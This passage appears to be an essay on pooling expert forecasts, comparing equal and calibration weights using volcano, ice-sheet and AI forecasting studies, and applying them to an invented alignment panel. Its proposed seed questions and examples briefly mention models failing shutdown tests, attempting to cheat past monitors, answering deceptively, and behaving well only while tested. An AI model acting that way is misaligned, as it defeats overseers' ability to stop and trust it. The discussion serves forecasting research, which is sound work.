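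They also checked 110 scenario probabilities against what happened. Of the 75 they classed as critical to life, 83% had a positive Brier skill score. This score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to that of a baseline forecast, here an "uninformed" one. For a single forecast, a positive score means only that it was closer to the outcome than the baseline. If the baseline is 50%, someone who gives 40% to an explosion that never happens gets a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

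The result is good evidence that the committee knew something about the volcano, but an uninformed baseline is easy to beat. A harder test would compare the weighted forecasts with the simple average of the same experts' answers, but Aspinall and Wadge do not report that comparison. They do report that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios, which is reassuring, although the scientists were judging their own record.

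An equally weighted panel could have gained some of the same benefits as the panel on Montserrat. Answering semi-confidentially made it easier for people to say what they believed about life-or-death questions, and local technicians had a say they probably wouldn't have had in a traditional hierarchy. Implausible results sometimes showed that people had interpreted the data differently.

### Equal weights for fieldwork in New Zealand

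GNS Science, New Zealand's earth science institute, developed a simpler system, the Volcano Life Risk Estimator, for deciding whether its staff could work on a restless volcano. Natalia Deligne and colleagues described it in 2018. Volcanologists estimate the chance of an eruption over a coming period, and their estimates count equally. The tool combines the result with the chance that an eruption would reach and kill someone at a given distance from the vent to give an hourly risk of death. A higher risk requires approval from a more senior manager.

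An invented example shows why equal weights may be good enough here. Suppose five volcanologists put the chance of an eruption in the next four weeks at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%. With equal weights, the mean is 4%. If someone at the work site would have a 50% chance of dying in an eruption, their risk of death is about 1 in 34,000 per hour. Giving the most worried volcanologist no weight would halve that risk to about 1 in 67,000. If the approval levels are a factor of ten apart, both figures will often lead to the same decision.

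The system therefore shows that equal weights and calibration weights can lead to the same decision, though it doesn't show that equal weights forecast eruptions as accurately. An institute that needs a new estimate whenever the volcano changes may reasonably prefer equal weights, which require no seed questions. A laboratory deciding each week whether to let an AI agent run unsupervised could reasonably do the same, as long as its thresholds were far enough apart.

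### The first ice-sheet elicitation and its critics

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty in projections of sea level. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) turned to experts because models could not yet predict how the ice would behave. They approached 26, and 13 responded. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100. One seed question was how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/2010.

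The study compared calibration weights with equal weights and with weights based on how experts rated their own confidence and expertise. Resources for the Future's *Quantifying Uncertainty on Thin Ice* notes that the calibration-weighted pool generally had the narrowest 90% ranges. For warming of about 3.5°C, that pool's estimate of the ice sheets' total contribution to sea level rise between 2010 and 2100 was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm.

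The Dutch researchers Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the answers in 2015 and objected most to the figure of 84 cm. The experts had disagreed widely about the worst case, especially for West Antarctica, but the published result showed little of that disagreement. De Vries and van de Wal argued that a few experts with very high estimates had happened to receive large weights. They also found that the upper figure could range from about 70 to 120 cm depending on the shape of the curve fitted to the three quantiles, and no expert had been asked about that shape.

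The questions had made this problem worse. The experts had estimated the rate of rise in 2100, but readers wanted the total over the century. To calculate the total, Bamber and Aspinall had to assume how the rate would change before then. De Vries and van de Wal sensibly advised organisers to ask for the quantity they intend to report.

Their own method weighted all the experts equally and kept the spread of their answers at each quantile. It gave a 95% value of 53 cm, with a middle range of 38 to 77 cm across experts. But a typical expert's 95% value can differ from the pool's. Suppose nine experts think a rise above 150 cm is impossible and the tenth gives it a 50% chance. The typical 95% value may be only 50 cm, yet an equally weighted pool gives a 5% chance of a rise above 150 cm, which someone designing a sea wall needs to know.

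Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that their critics, de Vries and van de Wal, had misunderstood the weights. The questionnaire had collected self-ratings, but the published result used only the Classical Model. They also argued that the critics' method amounted to averaging quantiles, which had failed the 5% calibration test in 18 of 33 expert panels. This is a strong objection to the 53 cm figure, but it doesn't describe the critics' method quite accurately. De Vries and van de Wal fitted a curve to the whole spread of the experts' answers and sampled from it, so their bands still showed the disagreement.

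De Vries and van de Wal continued the dispute in *Response to commentary* (2016). Neither side could point to an outcome that would settle which upper figure was better. Later work supports the critics' concern about curve-fitting. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found that projections for Antarctica depended considerably on how analysts interpreted experts' assessments, particularly for extreme outcomes.

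### The second ice-sheet elicitation

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported a larger study that avoided two of these problems. They asked experts for the total contribution by each date, and used a distribution that added as little as possible to the experts' quantiles. They held two-day workshops in 2018, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. They had invited nine others, but four could not attend and five did not wish to.

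The experts discussed the questions together to clear up ambiguities, then answered alone. But one person in each workshop still misread a definition or a baseline, and the analysts removed those people's answers, leaving 20 experts. On the second day everyone saw the preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did.

Each expert in Bamber and colleagues' study answered 16 seed questions. The best calibration score was 0.52 and the worst was about one in a hundred million. The team gave weight only to experts who scored above 0.01, which left six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one. Two of the eight, both from Washington, received 58% of the weight between them. An optimised cut-off would have given those two all the weight, so the team chose a lower one to keep both workshops represented.

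The calibration-weighted pool gave these estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise between 2000 and 2100. The team then added other causes, such as the expansion of warming water, to get these totals.

| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets: median | Ice sheets: 90% range | Total rise: median | Total rise: 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm | 69 cm | 36 to 126 cm |
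| 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm | 111 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

The supplement by Bamber and colleagues lets readers see the effect of the weights. Its figures leave out about 8 cm for the ice loss already under way in 2000–2010. It has two sets of calculations, one assuming that processes such as melting and the flow of ice into the sea vary independently, and the other using the experts' judgments of how they vary together.

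| Experts and weights, for 5°C of warming by 2100 | Processes | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, equal weights | Independent | 81 cm | 12 to 177 cm |
| Best two, optimised weights | Independent | 51 cm | 1 to 130 cm |
| Eight above the cut-off, equal weights | Linked | 46 cm | −1 to 179 cm |
| Eight above the cut-off, calibration weights | Linked | 43 cm | −1 to 170 cm |

Among the eight experts who passed, weighting changed the median by only 3 cm. Excluding the other 12 had a much larger effect. With equal weights, the mean was 86 cm for all 20 experts and 63 cm for the eight. Calibration weights then lowered it to 59 cm. The means for the two groups can be roughly compared because the mean of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts vary together. The Classical Model therefore affected the result mainly by excluding experts, and in this study it lowered the central estimate.

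The evidence on whether the lower estimate is better comes from the 16 seed questions. On these, the weighted pool of eight experts scored 0.63 for calibration, and the equal-weight pool of all 20 scored 0.13. The weighted pool was also more informative. But the same questions were used to set the weights, and the equal-weight pool would still have passed the usual 5% test. A planner could reasonably ask to see both results before choosing the height of a barrier.

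The experts also judged how the processes were related, such as how likely surface runoff was to exceed its 95% value if the flow of Greenland's ice into the sea exceeded its own. The probability would be 5% if the two were independent, but a very warm century could increase both. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the 95% value was 966 cm with the links and 823 cm without them. Organisers who split a question about AI into parts face the same difficulty, because one hidden cause, such as careless training, could make several failures more likely.

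Uncertainty had grown since the earlier study, although glaciologists had learned more. Bamber and colleagues think this was because research had revealed new ways for ice to be lost. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, examined which processes mattered most. This century, the main uncertainty for Greenland was surface melting. For the flow of Antarctic ice, it was how well floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. A research funder can use that breakdown, unlike a single pooled figure, to see where to look.

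### Climate scientists who declined to combine

In *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists individually and asked each for a probability distribution of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Most expected a few degrees, but one expected well under 1°C and gave a very narrow range. Morgan and Keith printed all 16 distributions side by side instead of combining them. An equally weighted pool would have shown the dissenter as a small bump containing about 6% of the probability.

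Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan, Keith and David Frame did the same with 14 scientists in 2010. For a moderate path of greenhouse warming, the experts' median estimates of the rise in temperature between 2000 and 2050 ran from 0.8°C to 1.8°C. Some experts' middle 50% ranges did not overlap. All 14 ranked cloud behaviour as the largest source of their uncertainty, but they disagreed about the importance of other processes.

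An earlier study by Zickfeld and colleagues (2007) is closer to the shutdown question because it asked for the probability of an event. Twelve scientists estimated how likely it was that warming of 4°C by 2100 would trigger a collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries heat north. Three gave a probability above 40%, and four gave one close to zero. An average would have fallen between two groups with different views of how the ocean works.

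Keith had argued against averaging in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996), pointing out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If experts disagree because they hold different models of the world, at most one model may be right, and counting its supporters doesn't show which. In the invented panel, adding two more researchers who share F's theory and also answer 90% would raise the mean for the shutdown statement from 36% to 50%, even if they had no new evidence.

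Morgan made a similar case in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). When experts disagree about the underlying science, he recommended working through the decision separately with each expert's judgment before considering whether to combine them. Doing so sometimes shows that the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose a funder could buy a precaution that would completely prevent the harm if the shutdown statement came true. If it costs 1% of that harm, it is worth buying at any probability above 1%, and all six researchers' answers are high enough to justify it. If it costs 95% of the harm, none of their answers are. If it costs 20%, the answers of D, E and F justify buying it, but those of A, B and C do not. The funder needs to decide how to weigh the researchers only in this last case.

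A mean of 36% would favour buying the precaution at that price, but it would also hide that half the panel disagrees. A funder who saw all six answers might first pay for a test that could show which group is right.

### Why decision-makers combine anyway

Defenders of pooling reply that someone will combine the judgments even if the organisers don't. A minister can build only one sea wall, so she must turn 14 distributions into one height, and she may do so by trusting the most famous scientist or the one who spoke last. Aspinall writes that in crises at other volcanoes, opinionated experts who sought publicity often had undue influence, and authorities acted on dangerous advice. The public quarrel over Guadeloupe also suggests that listing every view without explaining how to use them can leave officials worse off.

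This reply is strong when a decision can't wait. The linear pool also suits someone who wants to minimise expected losses, because the expected loss under the pool equals the weighted average of the expected losses under each expert's judgment. Pooling therefore adds no error beyond any error in the weights. Keith's point about counting supporters is an objection to equal weights. Calibration weights are one attempt to answer it, but they succeed only if experts who do well on the seed questions are more likely to have the right model.

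The two camps disagree less than they seem to. According to Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010), Aspinall warned in Nature that forcing experts into consensus can be counterproductive, and recommended building their uncertainty into the decision instead. In their reply to de Vries and van de Wal, Bamber and colleagues say that two schools of thought whose ranges do not overlap would normally be a reason to go back to the experts, because the question might be ambiguous or the experts might know different things. By that standard, the organisers of the example panel should go back to C and E, whose ranges don't overlap either, before calculating any average.

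Organisers can also publish individual experts' judgements alongside the combined result. The 2019 ice-sheet supplement charts the eight weighted experts' individual ranges for 2300 next to the pooled results. This still gives readers a single distribution if they need one, and lets those who reject the weights compare the pooled results with the individual ranges.

### Feedback, mechanisms and seed questions

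The volcano forecasters got feedback much sooner than the ice-sheet experts will. Most of the committee's probabilities covered one year, so it could score 110 of them. The first ice-sheet estimates that anyone can check are those for 2050. The 90% range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by that year is 1 to 27 cm with the lower warming path and 1 to 38 cm with the higher one. A measurement of 15 cm would fit both ranges, so it would hardly help to distinguish a good expert from a mediocre one.

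The Montserrat scientists held a wide range of opinions about what the volcano would do next, but they could draw one tree of possible events and argue about the probability of each branch. Glaciologists agreed on which processes to estimate but were divided over some of the causes. At the 2018 workshops, seven experts favoured natural variation as the cause of West Antarctica's recent ice loss, seven favoured outside influences such as warming, and eight gave the two equal weight. The scientists interviewed about the Atlantic currents disagreed about which processes mattered most, so a pool of their answers is harder to interpret.

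Both fields that used calibration weights found seed questions, but the seeds had different weaknesses. On Montserrat the organisers relied on facts about past disasters, although the volcano soon produced outcomes that could have made better seeds. Glaciologists regularly measure snowfall, melting and ice flow, so they can write seeds about real quantities in their own field. But the largest estimates for 2100 and beyond come from instabilities that scientists have hardly observed. An expert who gives accurate ranges for a year's ice loss in Iceland may still have the wrong model of how West Antarctica would collapse.

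## Testing whether calibration weights suit alignment questions

Alignment researchers face a harder version of the glaciologists' problem. Organisers can score forecasts of next year's safety tests but not forecasts about systems far more capable than people, so they need to know whether skill at forecasting the tests carries over to forecasting those systems. The most relevant evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because some of its 2022 forecasts can now be scored.

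### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

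Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, though. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend formula.

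Combining people's forecasts therefore mattered much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Calibration weights might still have helped, because they distinguish between individuals rather than groups. But they would have had to improve on a median that was already much better than the individual forecasts, though no better than extending a trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

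| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts clearly did better here, but these four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because faster progress in language models pushed them all in the same direction. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns, which assumes independence, makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four amount to one surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5.

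The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which was right for climate technology but wrong for AI. Organisers would therefore have given more weight to the experts if they had used only the AI questions as seeds, and to the superforecasters if they had used only these climate questions.

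The AI results are also evidence about distant seed questions. Superforecasters earned the title through accuracy on mostly geopolitical questions, and that record did not make them better than experts at forecasting AI benchmarks. They did beat the specialists in a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of a trial that tested whether AI models help people with laboratory work. Most respondents overestimated the help (the median forecast was 27% and the actual figure was 5%), but the superforecasters were the most accurate. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an earlier review, found surprisingly few good studies of this kind, so it remains unclear when a general forecasting record is worth more than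 knowledge of the subject.

### What the null result can show

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, a correlation near zero has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so a strong link between measured accuracy and long-run views is unlikely. Neither the participants worried about AI risk nor the sceptics can therefore claim that the better forecasters are on their side.

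Forecasting skill could still be moderately correlated with long-run views, because 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. If only a quarter of the variance in participants' scores reflected lasting skill and the rest came from luck, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.30 × √0.25 = 0.15, which could easily go undetected in this sample.

A lack of correlation can also hide a difference in spread. Suppose three accurate forecasters put a risk at 2%, 3% and 4%, and three inaccurate ones put it at 0.1%, 3% and 30%. Both medians are 3%, but the means are 3% and 11%, so weighting by accuracy would change a linear pool a great deal.

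The study's main limit is that it compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, not long-run accuracy, so it doesn't show how much short-run skill carries over, if any. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the subject offers "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on alignment questions either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

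If accuracy is unrelated to views about long-run risk, weighting thousands of people by accuracy would barely change the typical answer. But on a panel of six, most of the weight may fall on one or two people, who would in effect be chosen at random. The mean of two randomly chosen members of the example panel has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points around the full panel's mean of 36%, so weights that carry no information about shutdown would add substantial random error to the panel's estimate.

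The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, which is closer to what organisers need to know.

### A forecast about mathematics

One later AI forecast already has a partial answer. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%.

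AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents an internal system's proof that they can. The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

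One outcome does not show that the experts above 81% are better forecasters than those below 30%. Counting the 2040 forecast as settled, someone who said 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04, and someone who said 30% gets 0.49. Someone who gives 99% to every claim about AI would score better than both. A calibrated person's 30% forecasts also sometimes come true. The outcome was 2.7 times as likely on the higher forecast as on the lower one, so an organiser who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to have the better understanding of AI should now put the first one's chances at 73%.

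The second proof adds little evidence, because the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability probably produced both. Forecasters may also have been right for the wrong reasons. Many who gave high answers cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, which later reports identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it instead. The score therefore partly measures whether forecasters had read and believed that statement.

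The question's resolution rules make the scores even harder to interpret. LEAP's question depends on a report from the Clay Institute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. On his reading, no proof from 2026 can count by the end of 2027. His 2% would then earn an almost perfect score of 0.0004, while a forecaster who foresaw both proofs and said 90% would get 0.81. Reading the rules carefully is a forecasting skill, but not the one organisers of an alignment panel want to measure.

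Even a large set of questions may not distinguish good forecasters from slightly better ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems over a whole season. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much between questions that chance alone would usually produce a larger gap (*p* = 0.935).

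A forecast about mathematics also doesn't test what alignment researchers disagree about. A and F gave the shutdown statement 2% and 90%, but they could have given the same Millennium Prize forecast. They disagree about whether companies can make a capable system stop, and could easily agree about how capable it will be.

### Seed questions closer to alignment work

Better seeds would ask how AI systems behave in training and testing. Nobody appears to have published a test of such seeds on alignment researchers, so the following invented questions are only proposals:

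- An outside evaluator has run a shutdown test on a current model but has not published the result. In what percentage of runs did the model fail to comply?
- A second team will repeat a published experiment in which a monitoring tool caught 60% of a model's attempts to cheat. What percentage will it catch this time?
- A training method halved a small model's rate of deceptive answers. By what percentage will it reduce the rate in a model with ten times as many parameters?

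Each asks for a quantity, as the standard Classical Model requires.

The results of unpublished evaluations already exist, so organisers can score the panel within days. Using these evaluations also avoids a problem with questions that depend on what companies announce. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking ability. This seems to be partly because respondents overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores. But evaluators may hold back results because they are dull or alarming, so the organisers should take a complete batch of evaluations, or choose at random from one, without looking at the results first.

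Replications give everyone the same starting point, since they can all read the original paper. They test whether someone can tell a solid finding from a fragile one, which matters in a field that relies on a few striking experiments. But a researcher can do well by repeating the published figure, much as the no-change formula did well in the tournament. The organisers should therefore include some experiments that a reasonable person would expect to turn out differently when repeated. They should also leave out any experiment by a panel member.

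The question about a larger model comes closest to the dispute over whether lessons from training carry over to new situations. It is also the most expensive to answer, and few organisations besides the largest AI companies can run the experiment at an informative scale. Even then, it tests only a modest step. E and A might agree that a method will keep working in a model ten times larger, but disagree about whether it will work in a system that can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Seed questions about today's models cannot show which of them is right about such a system.

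### How good seeds can still mislead

Leaked answers can badly distort the weights. Suppose an expert's ranges miss six of ten true values: three fall below the ranges, three above, and two in each of the two middle intervals. The calibration score is 0.002, well below the usual cut-off. If leaks let the expert correct four of the missed ranges, the four intervals hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values, and the score rises to 0.83.

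Leaks are a realistic worry in AI. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems were spreading by 1 September, a week before OpenAI's announcement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge discussed the timing of the Riemann announcement with Anthropic's leadership, so some people at the company knew the answer before the public did. A seed question about either problem in the week before its announcement would have measured which respondents had well-informed colleagues.

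The safest seed questions are about experiments nobody has run yet. Alignment organisers could copy the format of the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, a competition for computer models that opens in December 2026. Entrants forecast the results of social science trials from the plans researchers write before analysing their data. An evaluator could publish a plan for a shutdown test, collect the panel's ranges and only then run the test.

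This does not and should not remove every advantage that laboratory employees have. An employee who has seen a result knows the answer to only one question, but one who understands how the company trains its models may also give better forecasts for the shutdown statement, and deserves weight for that. The organisers should ask all researchers which results they have seen or heard about, and drop the matching seeds for the whole panel.

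Seeds can also go out of date because AI systems change quickly. In late 2025 LEAP asked for the best score that AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so each problem moves the score by almost seven points. Alignment seeds should name the exact model and test, use far more than 15 runs, and have answers within a few months. A researcher who was well calibrated about last year's models may not be about next year's, so the organisers should recalculate the weights with fresh seeds each time they consult the panel.

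Seeds can unintentionally favour one research school. If most are about how often models misbehave in scenarios designed to make them do so, the true values will tend to be high, and E and F will do well because they generally expect trouble. If most come from companies' reports of successful fixes, A will do well. In both cases the weights would reward a general outlook that happened to suit the questions, as happened with the tournament's AI and climate questions. Asking each school for the same number of seeds reduces the problem, especially if a researcher from a rival school reviews them.

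### A procedure for choosing the weights

Organisers who want to try calibration weights can proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 20 seeds from at least five separate sources, such as different evaluators, models and research schools. The people who supply or review them do not sit on the panel.
2. Before anyone answers, publish the cut-off, the scoring method and the result that would justify using weights. Make equal weights the default.
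3. Have the panel answer the seeds and the question of interest in the same format and at the same time. For shutdown, the question could be the percentage of runs in which the first flagship model tested in 2028 will interfere.
4. When the seed results arrive, set the weights using all the sources except one, and test the weighted and equally weighted pools on the source left out. Repeat this for every source.
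5. Compare the pools' calibration, information and median errors separately. Include the no-change and trend formulas wherever past data exist.
6. Publish both pools if they differ enough to change a decision, along with the weights and the seed questions.

Leaving out a whole source is a stricter test than the random splits that Colson and Cooke used. Random splits would often put questions about the same model in both the weighting set and the test set, so a researcher who happened to understand that model would look skilled in both. Leaving out each source in turn tests whether skill carries over from one kind of alignment question to another, but not whether it carries over to questions about much more capable systems.

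The test is still weak with five sources. If weighting and equal weights were equally good and the comparisons were independent, weighting would win at least four of the five comparisons about 19% of the time and all five about 3%. The organisers should require weighting to win all five, or combine results from several panels. They should also keep equal weights if leaving out one source moves most of the weight to a different person.

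The sixth step matters because the choice of weights alone can reverse a funder's decision, as it could when C and D had all the weight. If the organisers published only the weighted answer, the funder would not know that different weights could reverse the decision.

### When each method is reasonable

Calibration weights are reasonable when the question closely resembles the seed questions and will have an answer within a year or two. A company might ask its researchers how often its next model will disobey stop orders after the usual training. It could draw seed questions from earlier models, check the answer after release and build up a record over many models. If the weights repeatedly improved forecasts on sources that weren't used to set them, ignoring them would waste information.

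Equal weights are currently the better choice for the shutdown statement. The six panel members have no record of answers to relevant seeds, and they disagree about how training will affect future models. If the organisers later obtain good seeds, they can calculate a weighted answer from the same judgments.

Equal weights are also the safer default for claims about systems far more capable than people, because no seed question can yet show who is right about such systems. A weighted pool would imply otherwise. Seed questions can still help if panellists see their results before giving their final answers. A researcher who learns that her 90% ranges missed six values out of ten has a good reason to widen them, and the organisers do not have to exclude her answers.

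## Reporting the spread of views

Anyone who weights the answers equally still has to decide what to publish. The six invented researchers on the example panel gave the shutdown statement 2%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 90%. Their median is 25%, but the nearest answers, 10% and 40%, are both 15 points away, so publishing only the median would describe a view that nobody on the panel holds.

The mean of 36% is close to D's answer. Most people on the example panel are fairly sure and contradict each other, but six unsure people who all said 36% would produce the same mean.

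Suppose a funder will pay for a precaution if the statement has more than a 30% chance of being true. The funder should pay if it uses the panel's mean, but wait if it uses the median. Neither figure shows that the panel is split, with three answers below the threshold and three above it, and that the decision therefore depends on which half is right.

The reasons behind the answers matter as well. B answered 5% mainly because the evaluator might not publish a suitable test in time, and would answer 25% if the evaluator firmly committed to publishing one. Even if nobody else changed their answer, the median would then rise to 32.5% and the mean to 39.5%, and the funder would have reason to pay whichever figure it used. One phone call to the evaluator might settle this, but the funder will know to make it only if the report mentions B's doubt.

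### What to print

For a small panel, the organisers should plot each person's answer as a dot on a line from 0% to 100%, with a bar from that person's lowest probability to their highest. With hundreds of respondents, a histogram is easier to read. When the answers are quantities, the organisers can draw each person's range above the pooled distribution. Any figure reported for a group needs the group's size beside it.

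They should also print at least two pooled figures, normally the mean and the median, and say which one they had chosen as the main result before they saw the answers. If the two are close, the choice hardly matters. If they are far apart, as with the 11-point gap on the example panel, readers should look at the individual answers.

The rest of the report should contain the exact question with its definitions, the best reasons on each side, the cruxes, and the number of people who declined or never replied. The organisers already have all of this by the time they calculate an average, so printing it takes little extra work.

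A report of a conditional forecast has to state the condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050. Quoting "2050" alone leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Someone who held both median views would give only a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%) of it happening by 2050.

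Reports of changing opinion should compare the same people, because otherwise changes in who answered can look like changes of mind. The institute did this with 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026. On a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The institute also reported that 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by as much, which the small rise in the mean would have hidden.

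### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

The spread of a panel's views has two parts: how unsure each person is, and how far people disagree with each other. For a yes-or-no question, let *pᵢ* be each person's probability and *m* the mean. If the outcome counts as 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the total variance under the pooled forecast is *m*(1 − *m*), and it splits exactly:

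*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)².

The first term on the right is the variance within people. It is 0 for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for someone at 50%. The second term is the variance between people, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer.

On the example panel, the total is 0.362 × 0.638 = 0.231. Of this, 0.116 is within people and 0.115 is between them, so uncertainty and disagreement contribute about equally. If all six had answered 36.2%, the total would still be 0.231, but all of it would be within people.

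The split gives a rough idea of what to do next. If six people all say 36% for the same reasons, more discussion will probably achieve little, and they need new evidence, such as a larger shutdown test. When much of the variance is between people, it helps to find out why they differ. Discussion can help if they have read the question differently or seen different evidence. If they hold different theories of how training shapes a model, an experiment on a crux is more promising, since eight weeks of conversation barely changed the two sides' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk.

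On a small panel, one person can greatly change the split. If F had declined, the share of the variance due to disagreement would have fallen from 50% to 36%. Organisers should therefore treat the split as a description of the people who answered, not as an estimate for the whole field.

### How LEAP reports its experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies the same split to a much larger group. Its 339 experts each completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

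The report also compares respondents with everyone invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents and 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and its overall results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as sceptical economists being less willing to reply than worried ones.

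For most quantities, each expert gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The institute fitted a beta distribution to each expert's three numbers if the quantity had both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution if it had only one. It then took the weighted average of these distributions, which is called a linear pool. The variance of the pool is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means.

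| Forecast | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Variance within experts | Variance between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 7.3% to 34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| The same share of drug sales, 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 48% | 52% |

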